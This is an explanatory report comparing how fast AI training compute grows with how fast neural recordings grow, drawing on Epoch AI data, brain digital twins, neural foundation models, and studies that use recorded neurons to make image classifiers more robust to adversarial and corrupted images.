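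Money is the most serious limit. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed a projection that, in the third quarter of that year, capital spending by five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations. A single training run is still a small part of this spending. But if the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would reach about $6 billion in mid-2027 and more than $260 billion in mid-2030.

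The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

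Training compute can grow faster than chip capacity for a while, because the largest runs use only a small part of the world's chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 30% utilisation, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, around 300 times what Grok 4 needed. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of capacity doubles every year, rising from 0.3% to 10% in about five years and to 100% in about eight. No developer could devote every chip in the world to one model, so growth in training compute will probably have to slow to the pace of chip capacity by the early 2030s, or sooner if money runs short.

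Epoch AI writes on its trends page that growth appears set to continue through 2030, but argues in its 2026 article on frontier labs that compute cannot keep growing at its current pace without an economic transformation. Both can be true if growth slows towards the end of the decade. Even then, the stock of compute would keep growing, because companies would keep installing chips and newer chips would be better.

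### The two rates side by side

Dividing the doubling time for recorded neurons by the doubling time for training compute gives the number of times compute doubles while the number of neurons doubles once. The number of neurons recorded with electrodes has doubled every 7.4 years (88.8 months) since the 1950s, and training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so the ratio is about 17. Seventeen doublings multiply training compute by more than 100,000. The table repeats the calculation for other recording measures, and for the slower growth of new chip capacity and of chip performance per dollar. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar.

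| One doubling of | Takes | Compute at its recent pace (5.2 months) | Compute at the pace of new chip capacity (9 months) | Compute with constant spending (1.7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, since the 1950s | 7.4 years | 140,000-fold | 900-fold | 20-fold |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, since 1990 | 5.2 years | 4,000-fold | 120-fold | 8-fold |
| Information rate of the largest recordings | 2.6 years | 64-fold | 11-fold | 3-fold |
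| Neurons recorded with calcium imaging | 1.6 years | 13-fold | 4.4-fold | 1.9-fold |

Using 7.4 years instead of 5.2 makes little difference over a decade of recordings, but it changes the result for compute by a factor of more than 30. The large numbers in the third column are therefore less precise than they look. They also sound more dramatic than the annual growth rates behind them, which are about 14% for electrode counts, about 54% for imaging counts and 400% for training compute. The gap described as "over 100,000-fold" can also be described as "seventeen doublings to one".

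A slowdown in AI would narrow the gap in growth rates without closing it. If training compute grew only as fast as new chip capacity, it would still double about seven times in the time electrode counts take to double once, and about twice in the time imaging counts take. Growth in recording may also slow. The imaging record was about a million neurons in both 2021 and 2025, while training compute, growing fivefold a year, increased more than 600-fold.

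### Computing power can be bought

This comparison is between the growth rates of two very different quantities. Training compute is an input that a company can buy. A developer who wants twice as much can order twice as many chips, or run the same chips for twice as long, without inventing anything. Raising the record for simultaneously recorded neurons usually takes a better probe, microscope or indicator. The brain also sets limits, since extra probes damage the tissue they are supposed to record.

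Training compute is also a total over time, so doubling the length of a run doubles the compute, whereas doubling the length of a neural recording doesn't change the number of neurons counted. The closest AI equivalent to a simultaneous count is the number of operations a training cluster performs per second. This has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2020, after excluding the 1.4-fold yearly increase in run length. This comparison is fairer, and the resulting doubling time of 6.5 months is still much shorter than any for neurons.

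The gap narrows further when a single chip is compared with a single recording instrument. The chips used in frontier training have doubled in speed about every two years since 2018. The number of neurons recorded at once has doubled every 1.6 years with imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes. Total training compute doubles every five months, faster than chip speed, mostly because developers use more chips for longer, which is largely a matter of money.

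If the budget for a frontier training run stayed the same each year, its compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, doubling every 1.7 years. Longer runs would not speed this up, because each extra day on the same chips costs money. At that rate, AI training compute would grow nearly as fast as the number of neurons recorded simultaneously with calcium imaging, and about three times as fast as the number recorded with electrodes.

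This comparison is still uneven because it adjusts for spending only on the AI side. The surveys of recorded neurons give the number of cells captured in each experiment but not the cost. Some of the growth in those counts came from spending more, for instance on six Neuropixels probes for one mouse instead of one. If the cost of a record-setting experiment has risen, the number of neurons recorded per dollar has grown more slowly than the counts, and electrodes are further behind than the doubling times suggest. If cheaper probes and cameras have instead brought that cost down, electrodes are less far behind. Settling the question would take a price history for recordings like the one Epoch AI has assembled for chips.

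Because the gap is partly due to money, it is not fixed by the nature of machines and brains. A funder might be able to speed up recording, which is the hope expressed in the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI safety*. But AI companies are already spending the money, and a model is just as capable whether its compute came from a larger budget or a better chip. The actual five-month doubling therefore matters more than the hypothetical 1.7-year one for predicting which field will reach its goals first.

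### Compute is only a proxy for capability

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI called training compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributed about two thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. Even so, a large training run can disappoint. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the cool reception of GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

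Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this is equivalent to compute growing 15-fold a year, or doubling about every three months. By this measure, growth in training compute alone understates how fast AI is advancing.

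Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price users pay to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. A 49% improvement in chip performance per dollar can explain only a small part of these declines. Most of the rest must come from other changes, such as more efficient models and software.

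The measured growth of AI capability depends on the scale used. The Epoch AI capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and models without that ability have improved by 6 points a year. The index has therefore risen linearly as compute has grown exponentially, and a new training method sped up the rise. The index cannot meaningfully "double", because its zero point is arbitrary, and a 100,000-fold increase in compute does not mean a 100,000-fold increase in ability.

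Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a finished model, which is large for reasoning models and AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Growth rates do not show how much is enough

Even with a perfect measure of capability, comparing doubling times would not show how long either field will take to reach a goal, because that also depends on how far away the goal is. As in the whole-brain projections, a quantity that doubles every *D* years takes *D* × log₂ *k* years to grow to *k* times its present amount, and the ratio of two doubling times gives no information about *k*.

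Suppose an alignment project needs electrode recordings with twice as many neurons as today's, which would take one doubling time, or 5.2 years. If an AI system dangerous enough to need the project's results required 100 times today's training compute, it would arrive in 2.9 years at the recent pace, before the recordings were available. If it required a million times today's compute, it would arrive in 8.6 years at the same pace, leaving more than three years to use the recordings.

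Projects can differ just as much in how much neural recording they need. A project that could use existing recordings would not have to wait for larger ones, but one that needed four times as many neurons would have to wait 10.4 years. Training compute would grow about 17 million-fold in that time if nothing slowed it.

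## How much is gained by recording more neurons

The growth rate of recordings doesn't measure how much researchers learn from the extra neurons. The easiest benefit to measure is how much better a model predicts neural activity when it has more data. In most studies, each doubling of the data improves prediction slightly, and the gains often shrink as the data grow. Much also depends on the task, since some models need neurons recorded simultaneously, while others can learn from separate recordings of many animals.

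### Predicting a neuron from its neighbours

Stevenson and Kording's 2011 paper on the seven-year doubling time also tested what larger recordings are good for. They compared two kinds of model. One predicts a neuron's spikes from something outside the brain, such as the direction of a hand movement. The curve that relates this variable to the neuron's firing rate is its tuning curve. Because such a model treats each neuron separately, recording a thousand others does nothing for its predictions. The alternative is to include the activity of the other recorded neurons. According to Musacchio, the accuracy of these interaction models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, *N*, in both motor and visual cortex:

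accuracy = α + β log₂ N.

Every doubling of *N* then adds the same amount, β. Going from 500 neurons to 1,000 helps only as much as going from 50 to 100, although it takes ten times as many additional neurons. Stevenson and Kording expected the gain per doubling to shrink eventually. Their recordings missed nearly all the cells that influence a given neuron, but once a recording includes most of them, there is little left to gain.

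A broader test found signs of levelling off. Stevenson, London and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Connectivity and Tuning Curves in Populations of Simultaneously Recorded Neurons*, analysed ten data sets from six brain areas in four species, each with at least 30 neurons. In the cortex, the activity of 10 to 30 other neurons was enough to predict a neuron's spikes better than its tuning curve did. As they added more neurons, accuracy followed a hyperbola towards a maximum. A simple hyperbola has the form

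accuracy = A × N / (N + K),

where *A* is the maximum and *K* is the number of neurons at which the model gets halfway there. Doubling from *K* to 2*K* neurons raises accuracy from 50% to 67% of the maximum. The next three doublings raise it to 80%, 89% and 94%. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, was an exception. Accuracy there was still rising in proportion to the number of neurons, possibly because the neurons were only weakly correlated.

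Logarithmic and hyperbolic curves look alike over a short range, and a maximum estimated from small recordings may not hold for large ones. In *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*, Stringer and Pachitariu (2024) report that for many tasks the amount of information keeps increasing beyond 10,000 neurons. They caution that nobody yet knows how much of this extra information is meaningful.

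Larger recordings also require more complicated models. *N* neurons form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form almost 500,000. A model with a separate term for each pair soon has too many terms to estimate from an hour or two of data. Mayzel and Schneidman (2025) report that models based on pairs describe tens of neurons very accurately, but that accurate models of more than 100 neurons have to include interactions among larger groups. Small recordings cannot reveal such interactions, which is a reason to record many neurons together.

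### How digital twins learn

A digital twin that predicts neurons' responses to images or films usually has two parts. The core is an artificial neural network, shared by all the modelled neurons, that turns an image into a set of features. Each neuron has its own readout, a set of weights that combines the features into a prediction of that neuron's response.

The mouse model in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) is a typical example. The researchers showed six mice tens of thousands of natural images while recording a total of 29,608 neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. The model's core applies four layers of filters to each image. Each neuron's readout then specifies which part of the image the neuron responds to and which features matter there.

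A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not predict its responses fully. The researchers therefore showed 500 test images ten times each. The part of a neuron's response that repeats across showings is its explainable variance, and a twin's score is the share of that variance the twin predicts. The scores cover only the 14,504 neurons, about half, that responded reliably enough to include.

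*NeuroAI for AI safety* brings together ten studies of such models to estimate how much recording a good twin needs. In each of three visual areas, the share of explainable variance predicted fits the curve

share = σ(a log t + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here *t* is the recording time, and *a* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. It rises slowly, then almost in a straight line, and flattens as it approaches 100%. Mineault and his co-authors extended the curves to estimate how much recording time a twin would need to predict 80% of the explainable variance.

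| Visual area | Projected recording time to reach 80% |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 3 hours |
| Mouse V1 | 8 hours |
| Macaque V4, which processes more complex shapes | 26 hours |

A single session with Neuropixels probes lasts at most three or four hours. That is long enough for macaque V1, but studying V4 would require implants that work for days or imaging that can return to the same cells. These requirements are modest compared with how much the field has left to explain. The roadmap recalls that Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained.

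However, the projections apply to favourable conditions. Nine of the ten studies used still natural images, and the test images were generally similar to the training images. A twin that scores 80% on such images could do much worse on images unlike its training set. The studies also prepared their data in different ways, which makes the three areas hard to compare.

More recent evidence is encouraging. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex that was trained on natural videos and also accurately predicted responses to still images and noise patterns. This is a real test of generalisation, although noise patterns represent little of what a mouse might see.

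### The core needs far more data than the readouts

The projected times are for predicting individual neurons, which depends mainly on learning their readouts. The core is more valuable for understanding vision, because it summarises what a brain area computes and can be reused for other neurons and other animals. It also limits how well any neuron can be predicted. If a core's features can account for only 70% of a neuron's explainable variance, recording more from that neuron will not raise the score to 80%.

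The roadmap reanalyses a 2021 study of mouse V1 by Lurz and colleagues to see how the readout and the core each improve with data. The slope *a* was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. For the core, the amount of data is the recording time multiplied by the number of neurons.

Rearranging the curve shows how large this difference is. If the logarithms are natural ones,

share / (1 − share) = e^c × t^a.

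The left-hand side is the ratio of what the model explains to what it misses. Doubling the data multiplies this ratio by 2^a, which is 2.19 for the readout and 1.11 for the core. The table starts both at 50% and treats them separately, although in practice the core also limits the readout.

| Amount of data | Readout | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 69% | 53% |
| 4 times | 83% | 55% |
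| 16 times | 96% | 60% |
| 1,024 times | Over 99.9% | 74% |

Getting from 50% to 80% takes about 3.4 times as much data for the readout and about 10,000 times as much for the core. The second number is very uncertain because it extrapolates a fit to one study far beyond the data. Even if the core's true slope were twice as high, the core would still need about 100 times as much data.

### Pooling recordings across animals

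Researchers can train the core on pooled data from different neurons, sessions and animals, as long as they know what each animal was seeing, so they don't need one large recording. In an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' work, which the roadmap discusses, a core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice needed 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to perform as well as a model trained on 76 minutes of data from that mouse alone.

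A laboratory can double its training data for digital twins by recording twice as many mice with the microscope it already has, which weakens the link between digital twins and the record number of neurons recorded at once. The roadmap tentatively concludes that, with the model's core learned from pooled data, sessions of two to three hours should be enough for good models of individual neurons in the visual areas of mice and macaques. It considers the path to human twins more speculative, partly because researchers rarely record single neurons in the human visual cortex.

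Several groups have taken pooling further with neural foundation models. These are large networks trained on recordings from many animals or people, which researchers can then adapt to different tasks. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used 323 recording sessions from the visual cortex of 73 mice, with more than 2.3 million neurons in total, or about 7,000 per session. The model can predict neural activity from video, from the activity a second earlier or from other neurons, and can infer from neural activity where a mouse is looking and how fast it is running.

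More data improved the model on every task, but making the model bigger stopped helping at around 80 million parameters, and a version with 300 million did about as well. Language model developers, by contrast, have had enough text to keep benefiting from much larger models. Willeke and colleagues conclude that brain models are limited by the amount of data rather than by computing power.

*iBrain* (2026) describes a model trained on up to 7,160 hours of recordings. Half are recordings of spikes, and half are of signals that electrodes in or on the brain pick up from many neurons at once. The table shows how much each model gained from more data. The OmniMouse scores are for its 5-million-parameter version and are correlations between predicted and actual values. The iBrain scores are R², the share of variation that the model accounts for.

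| Model and task | Increase in data | Score before and after | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMouse, predicting activity from past activity | 8 to 323 sessions | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.007 |
| OmniMouse, the same with video | 8 to 323 sessions | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.013 |
| OmniMouse, inferring behaviour | 8 to 323 sessions | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.019 |
| *iBrain*, MC-Maze test | 500 to 7,160 hours | 0.882 to 0.914 | 0.008 |
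| *iBrain*, Area2-Bump test | 500 to 7,160 hours | 0.887 to 0.903 | 0.004 |

All these gains are small, but the raw scores understate some of them. On the MC-Maze test, iBrain was already close to the maximum of 1, and the extra data removed about 27% of the remaining error. The OmniMouse scores include random variation that no model could predict, so their true maximum is well below 1. Still, raising the OmniMouse scores by 0.04 to 0.10 took about 40 times as much data, and iBrain's gains shrank beyond 2,000 hours.

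One likely reason is that another hour from the same animal doing the same task repeats much of the existing training data. A different problem is that recordings vary, because electrodes end up in different places and no two mammals have the same neurons. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) reports on a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people. The training helped with eight movement-decoding tasks, but the researchers thought scaling up was unlikely to overcome differences between sensors or the narrow range of movements in the data. *BrainWideBench* (2026) likewise describes differences between sessions and animals as critical. *Not All Sessions Are Equal* (2025) proposes choosing which sessions to train on, since it is unclear whether every session helps.

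If this diagnosis is right, a new task or a different kind of stimulus may help more than another million neurons. Willeke and colleagues also hope that larger and richer data sets will produce sudden new abilities, as they believe happened with language models. That is possible, but so far it is only an analogy, and the improvements they measured were gradual.

### Better methods can replace some recording

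In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared using more data with other ways of improving a brain model. They tested over 600 image-recognition networks against eight data sets from macaques and people, including electrode recordings, fMRI and EEG. They fitted a readout from each network's features to the recorded responses and measured how well it predicted responses to new images.

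Training the networks on more images, with more compute, made them better at predicting brain responses, but only up to a point, and many different designs ended up at about the same level. This suggests that ordinary progress in computer vision alone will not produce an accurate model of the visual cortex. Adjusting the networks using brain data improved predictions further, but usually by no more than 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 1 means predicting everything except noise. In one network, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at recognising images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

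The largest gains came from fitting the readouts to more images with recorded responses, and they grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images over the range tested. The fitted curve levelled off a little above 0.9 for the largest set of macaque electrode recordings and at around 0.8 for one large fMRI data set.

Gokce and colleagues also improved scores without new recordings, by designing a readout that shares most of its parameters among subjects. On average, it needed less than a tenth as many parameters as separate linear readouts. It raised the score on the macaque recordings from 0.801 to 0.846, but it did worse than the linear readouts on two of the six data sets, and the average improvement was only 0.011. Better analysis can therefore sometimes substitute for a lot of extra data, but not reliably.

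### Dimensionality and what a sample can reveal

Pooling separate recordings cannot replace simultaneous recording for activity that arises inside the brain, such as changes in alertness. The number of neurons researchers need to record together depends on the activity's dimensionality, which is the number of independent patterns it contains.

If the activity of 100 neurons always rose and fell together, a single number would describe the whole group. The group's activity would have one dimension, and recording one neuron would reveal as much as recording all 100. If every neuron varied independently, the activity would have 100 dimensions, and an unrecorded neuron's activity could not be inferred from the others. Activity in real brains falls between these extremes.

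The roadmap estimates dimensionality for worms, zebrafish and mice by counting the patterns of joint activity that show up reliably in existing recordings. The number of dimensions, *d*, grew with the number of neurons sampled according to a power law:

d = k × N^γ.

The exponent γ ranged from 0.5 in a zebrafish study to 0.91 in a mouse study. Doubling the number of neurons recorded therefore revealed between 41% and 88% more dimensions. If the exponent were 0, a sample would already contain every pattern, and if it were 1, each new neuron would add as much as the last.

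If the power law holds for the whole brain, a recording with coverage *q* reveals a share *q*^γ of its dimensions.

| Recording in a mouse with 100 million neurons | Coverage | Dimensions revealed if γ = 0.5 | Dimensions revealed if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons | 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 1 million neurons | 1% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 10 million neurons | 10% | 32% | 12% |

With the lower exponent, a small sample is much more informative than its coverage suggests, but with the higher one it is only slightly more informative. The roadmap estimates a total of about 30 dimensions in a worm, hundreds in a zebrafish and 10,000 to a million in a mouse. Even a million is only about 1% of the number of neurons in a mouse, so complete coverage may not be necessary. But the hundredfold range for mice is too wide to determine how large a sample would be enough.

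Earlier work made small samples look more adequate. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* (2017) describes an analysis of 80 neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, in which a subset of the data gave similar dimensions to the whole set. Stringer and Pachitariu point out that such results may have come from recording few neurons during few tasks. Larger recordings in the mouse visual cortex later revealed many more dimensions. Yet grid cells, which help animals keep track of their position, seem to have six dimensions whatever the animal is doing, so there may be no single number of dimensions for a whole brain.

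The length of a recording also matters, because a data set cannot contain more independent patterns, or dimensions, than it has time points. The nine-minute recording of a million neurons sampled each one about 1,200 times, so it could reveal at most about 1,200 dimensions. Recording for longer would raise that limit, but adding neurons would not. The animal also has to do enough different things for the patterns to appear.

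Larval zebrafish are well suited to testing how much a sample misses, because calcium imaging already captures about 80% of their neurons. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for predicting activity across the zebrafish brain, with open data and code. Researchers can hide some of the recorded neurons and measure how much worse the predictions become. Longer recordings seem to help in zebrafish too. Willeke and colleagues cite POCO, a model trained mostly on about 77,000 zebrafish neurons, which predicted activity better when trained on longer recordings.

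### What logarithmic returns mean over time

When each doubling adds a fixed amount, exponential growth in recording produces only linear improvement. If the number of neurons doubles every *D* years and each doubling adds β to a score, then after *T* years the score is

score = starting score + β × T/D.

The table assumes that each doubling adds one percentage point, which is within the range of the OmniMouse and iBrain results. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because those models improved with more sessions and hours rather than with more neurons recorded at once.

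| Growth of recordings | Doubling time | Increase in size over ten years | Improvement in score over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode counts since the 1950s | 7.4 years | 2.6-fold | 1.4 points |
| Electrode counts since 1990 | 5.2 years | 3.8-fold | 1.9 points |
| Information rate of the largest recordings | 2.6 years | 14-fold | 3.8 points |
| Electrode counts at the pace the roadmap considers feasible with enough funding | 2 years | 32-fold | 5.0 points |
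| Calcium imaging counts | 1.6 years | 76-fold | 6.3 points |

Even a 76-fold increase would raise a score of 60% to only about 66%. Halving the doubling time would double the yearly improvement. AI developers also face diminishing returns, but at its recent pace training compute doubles about 23 times in a decade, compared with about twice for electrode counts.

Prediction scores leave out some of the most important benefits of large recordings. Neurons in the visual cortex are active even when an animal sees nothing, and the reason was long unclear. Stringer and Pachitariu describe how researchers used recordings of large populations to link much of this activity to movements of the animal's face. Later studies found that movement affects activity across the whole mouse brain, even while the animal performs a sensory task. Some neuroscientists who thought they were studying decisions or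 working memory may therefore have been measuring movement instead.

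## What recordings have contributed to alignment so far

The clearest contribution of neural recordings to safer AI so far is in image recognition. Image classifiers became harder to fool when researchers trained them to process pictures more like an animal's visual cortex does. The gains are much smaller than those from a standard engineering method, and other researchers have since matched some of these gains without brain data. The number of recorded neurons has rarely been the main obstacle.

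### Training image classifiers on brain data

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, such as the chihuahua that a model labelled as a microwave. A model is adversarially robust if only a large change can fool it. Researchers also test models on everyday corruptions, such as blur, fog or random noise.

The experiment with the most neurons is by Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. They showed mice 5,100 grey photographs while a microscope recorded about 8,000 neurons at once in V1. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the neurons' responses were. They then trained a network to classify small images, and penalised it when its internal features made two photographs more or less alike than the mouse's neurons did. Training minimised

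L = L_task + α × L_similarity,

where L_task measures classification errors, L_similarity measures the mismatch with the mouse, and α sets how much the mismatch counts.

Under the heaviest noise, this network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without brain data. The raw recordings were too noisy to produce this improvement, so Li and colleagues had to train a digital twin of the neurons first and take the similarities from its cleaner predictions.

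Three other experiments used far fewer neurons. In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues gave image classifiers a fixed first stage that imitates V1. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues trained one network both to classify images and to predict the responses of V1 neurons. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained a network to match activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area whose activity closely predicts which objects a monkey recognises. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI safety* lists the gains in accuracy over networks trained without brain data.

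| Experiment | Neurons and images | Use of the recordings | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 in mouse V1, 5,100 images | Matching the similarities between images | 12.9 to 22.5% under random noise |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2020 | 102 in macaque V1, 450 textures and noise patterns | Building a V1-like first stage | 18.1 to 37.1% under strong adversarial attack |
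| Safarani and colleagues | 458 in macaque V1, 24,075 images | Predicting neural responses as a second task | 9.0% under everyday corruptions |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2022 | 188 in macaque IT, 2,880 images | Matching a late layer of the network to IT | 9.6 to 20.9% under weak adversarial attack |

The largest gain came from the dataset with the fewest neurons, although the tests differ too much for a fair ranking. The neurons also did not have to be recorded together. Safarani and colleagues pooled their 458 neurons from 32 sessions with a 32-channel electrode, about 14 neurons per session.

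Dapello and colleagues called for larger data sets in 2022. But their results suggest that the variety of images matters at least as much as the number of neurons, since the gains carried over to images in a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the training set. Recording ten times as many neurons with the same images might not have extended the gains to those objects.

### How the gains compare with adversarial training

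All of these gains are over undefended networks. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly.

Li and colleagues compared mouse data with adversarial training as defences against attack. Digital photographs usually store 256 levels of brightness for each pixel. To fool the undefended network on a typical test image, an attacker had to change pixels by up to about 0.6 of a level. Mouse data raised this to about 0.9, and adversarial training raised it to about 7.4. A scrambled version of the mouse data raised it to nearly 0.8, so roughly half of the small gain had nothing to do with what the neurons encoded. However, adversarial training protects best against the type of attack used in training and can do poorly against others, which is a point in favour of brain data.

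The largest gains in the table are also the least certain. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to test a large collection of vision models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack combines different attacks because some defences only disrupt the calculations an attacker relies on, which makes a model look robust when it isn't. A problem of this kind prevented AutoAttack from running on the seven models with a V1-like first stage, and Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated those models' robustness. Among the 118 models they could test, average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Some of the best predictors were tests of whether a model recognises objects by shape or by texture.

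The roadmap's simulations suggest how much brain data could help under ideal conditions. Mineault and his co-authors replaced the brain with a small artificial network, the "teacher", made robust by adversarial training. They trained "student" networks on simple one-dimensional patterns. Some students learned only from the correct labels, while others also had to match the teacher's internal activity. With the smallest training set and one attack strength, accuracy was as follows:

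| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher helped a great deal, but less than adversarial training did. Combining the two improved on adversarial training alone by at most 1%. The roadmap estimates that developers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the compute.

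Frontier training compute doubles about every five months, so by this estimate even perfect recordings of a robust brain would provide a benefit equal to about five months of growth. The comparison is very loose because the simulations used toy tasks, the conversion from accuracy to compute comes from work on small photographs, and AI companies do not use their largest training runs for robust image classifiers. The simulations also favored brain data, because the experimenters could read the teacher's activity without error. When they added noise in a second set of simulations with small photographs, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

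Adding compute is also a difficult solution. According to the roadmap, the most robust classifiers of small photographs took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 and were still worse than people. Reaching human robustness on ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs, would take several orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 used. A principle from neuroscience that removed the need for that compute would be worth far more than 1%, but none of the experiments so far has found one.

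### How much the gains depend on the brain

Li and colleagues hoped to find out why mouse data helped, so that developers could use the underlying principle without large recordings. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) appears to give much of the answer. When the model of mouse V1 represented two photographs similarly, their pixels were usually similar too, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two measures of similarity.

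They therefore replaced the mouse data with a simple rule based on the pixel similarity of two images, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. If the similarity was above a threshold, usually 0.8, the network had to treat the images as nearly identical. If it was below −0.8, the network had to treat them as opposites. It had to treat all other pairs as unrelated. The rule worked about as well as the mouse data against random noise and two kinds of attack. Both methods failed against a third kind, which suggests that they provide much the same protection.

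The recordings were still useful, since they led researchers to a method nobody had been using. But the useful part of 8,000 neurons' activity amounted to a comparison of pixels. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) had already hinted at this with monkey V1, where only about ten neurons could be observed at once. Training on real responses improved object recognition, but so did training on random data with the same statistics.

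Activity from later visual areas may improve robustness more than activity from V1. V1 responds mainly to simple features such as edges, and later areas contain more of what makes recognition stable. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tested this with human brain activity from seven successive visual areas. The later the area used to guide a network's training, the more robust the network became, and random or shuffled data gave no benefit.

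Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) got weaker results in *Monkey upload*, using recordings of individual neurons and small groups of neurons. They matched three layers of a network to 166 neurons in macaque V1, 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT, then tested the network on 19 kinds of corruption. Of the three ways they tried to measure the match, the best improved robustness to four kinds of corruption, a second improved it for one, and the third improved it for none. With the best method, correctly paired data beat shuffled data on nine of the 19 kinds, so the content of the recordings mattered, but another method worked just as well with shuffled data.

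Jain and colleagues also ask for larger neural data sets. Changing only the matching method raised the number of image corruptions on which their network improved from none to four, so their results don't show that more neurons would be enough. Their network was also weak, with about 45% accuracy on clean images.

### Whether neurons are as robust as people

This approach assumes that the neurons being copied are more robust than the best artificial networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in a monkey in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They showed it images, trained a model to predict the responses at 21 sites in IT, and used the model to design small changes to the images that should alter each site's response as much as possible. The next day they showed the monkey the altered images, improved the model with the new recordings and repeated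 the process. Over the last four days of the six-day experiment, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

The recording sites were about a tenth as sensitive to small image changes as units in an ordinary classifier, but slightly more sensitive than units in classifiers with adversarial training. The true sensitivity can only be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the neurons. Small changes to a picture from the category that activated a site least could make the site respond as strongly as it did to the category that activated it most.

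People are nonetheless hard to fool with such images, perhaps because the brain combines many neurons in a way that cancels out their individual errors. Guo and colleagues could not tell whether this happens, because they attacked one site at a time and measured neurons rather than what the monkey perceived. Larger simultaneous recordings could help answer the question if researchers showed the animals adversarial images. Most recordings used to train classifiers contain only responses to clean images, which the roadmap names as a bottleneck.

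Alignment also needs more from vision than robustness. A robot that people instruct in words should categorize objects as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four of the most robust classifiers with 60 people. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one labeling an image a lion and the other a race car, and asked the participants to choose between the two labels.

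Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches any given answer, but their similar scores show that none was consistently closer to human judgement. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues measured this gap with an online survey and no recordings, and behaviour is often the cheaper source of information about what people mean.

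### What complete data revealed about a microprocessor

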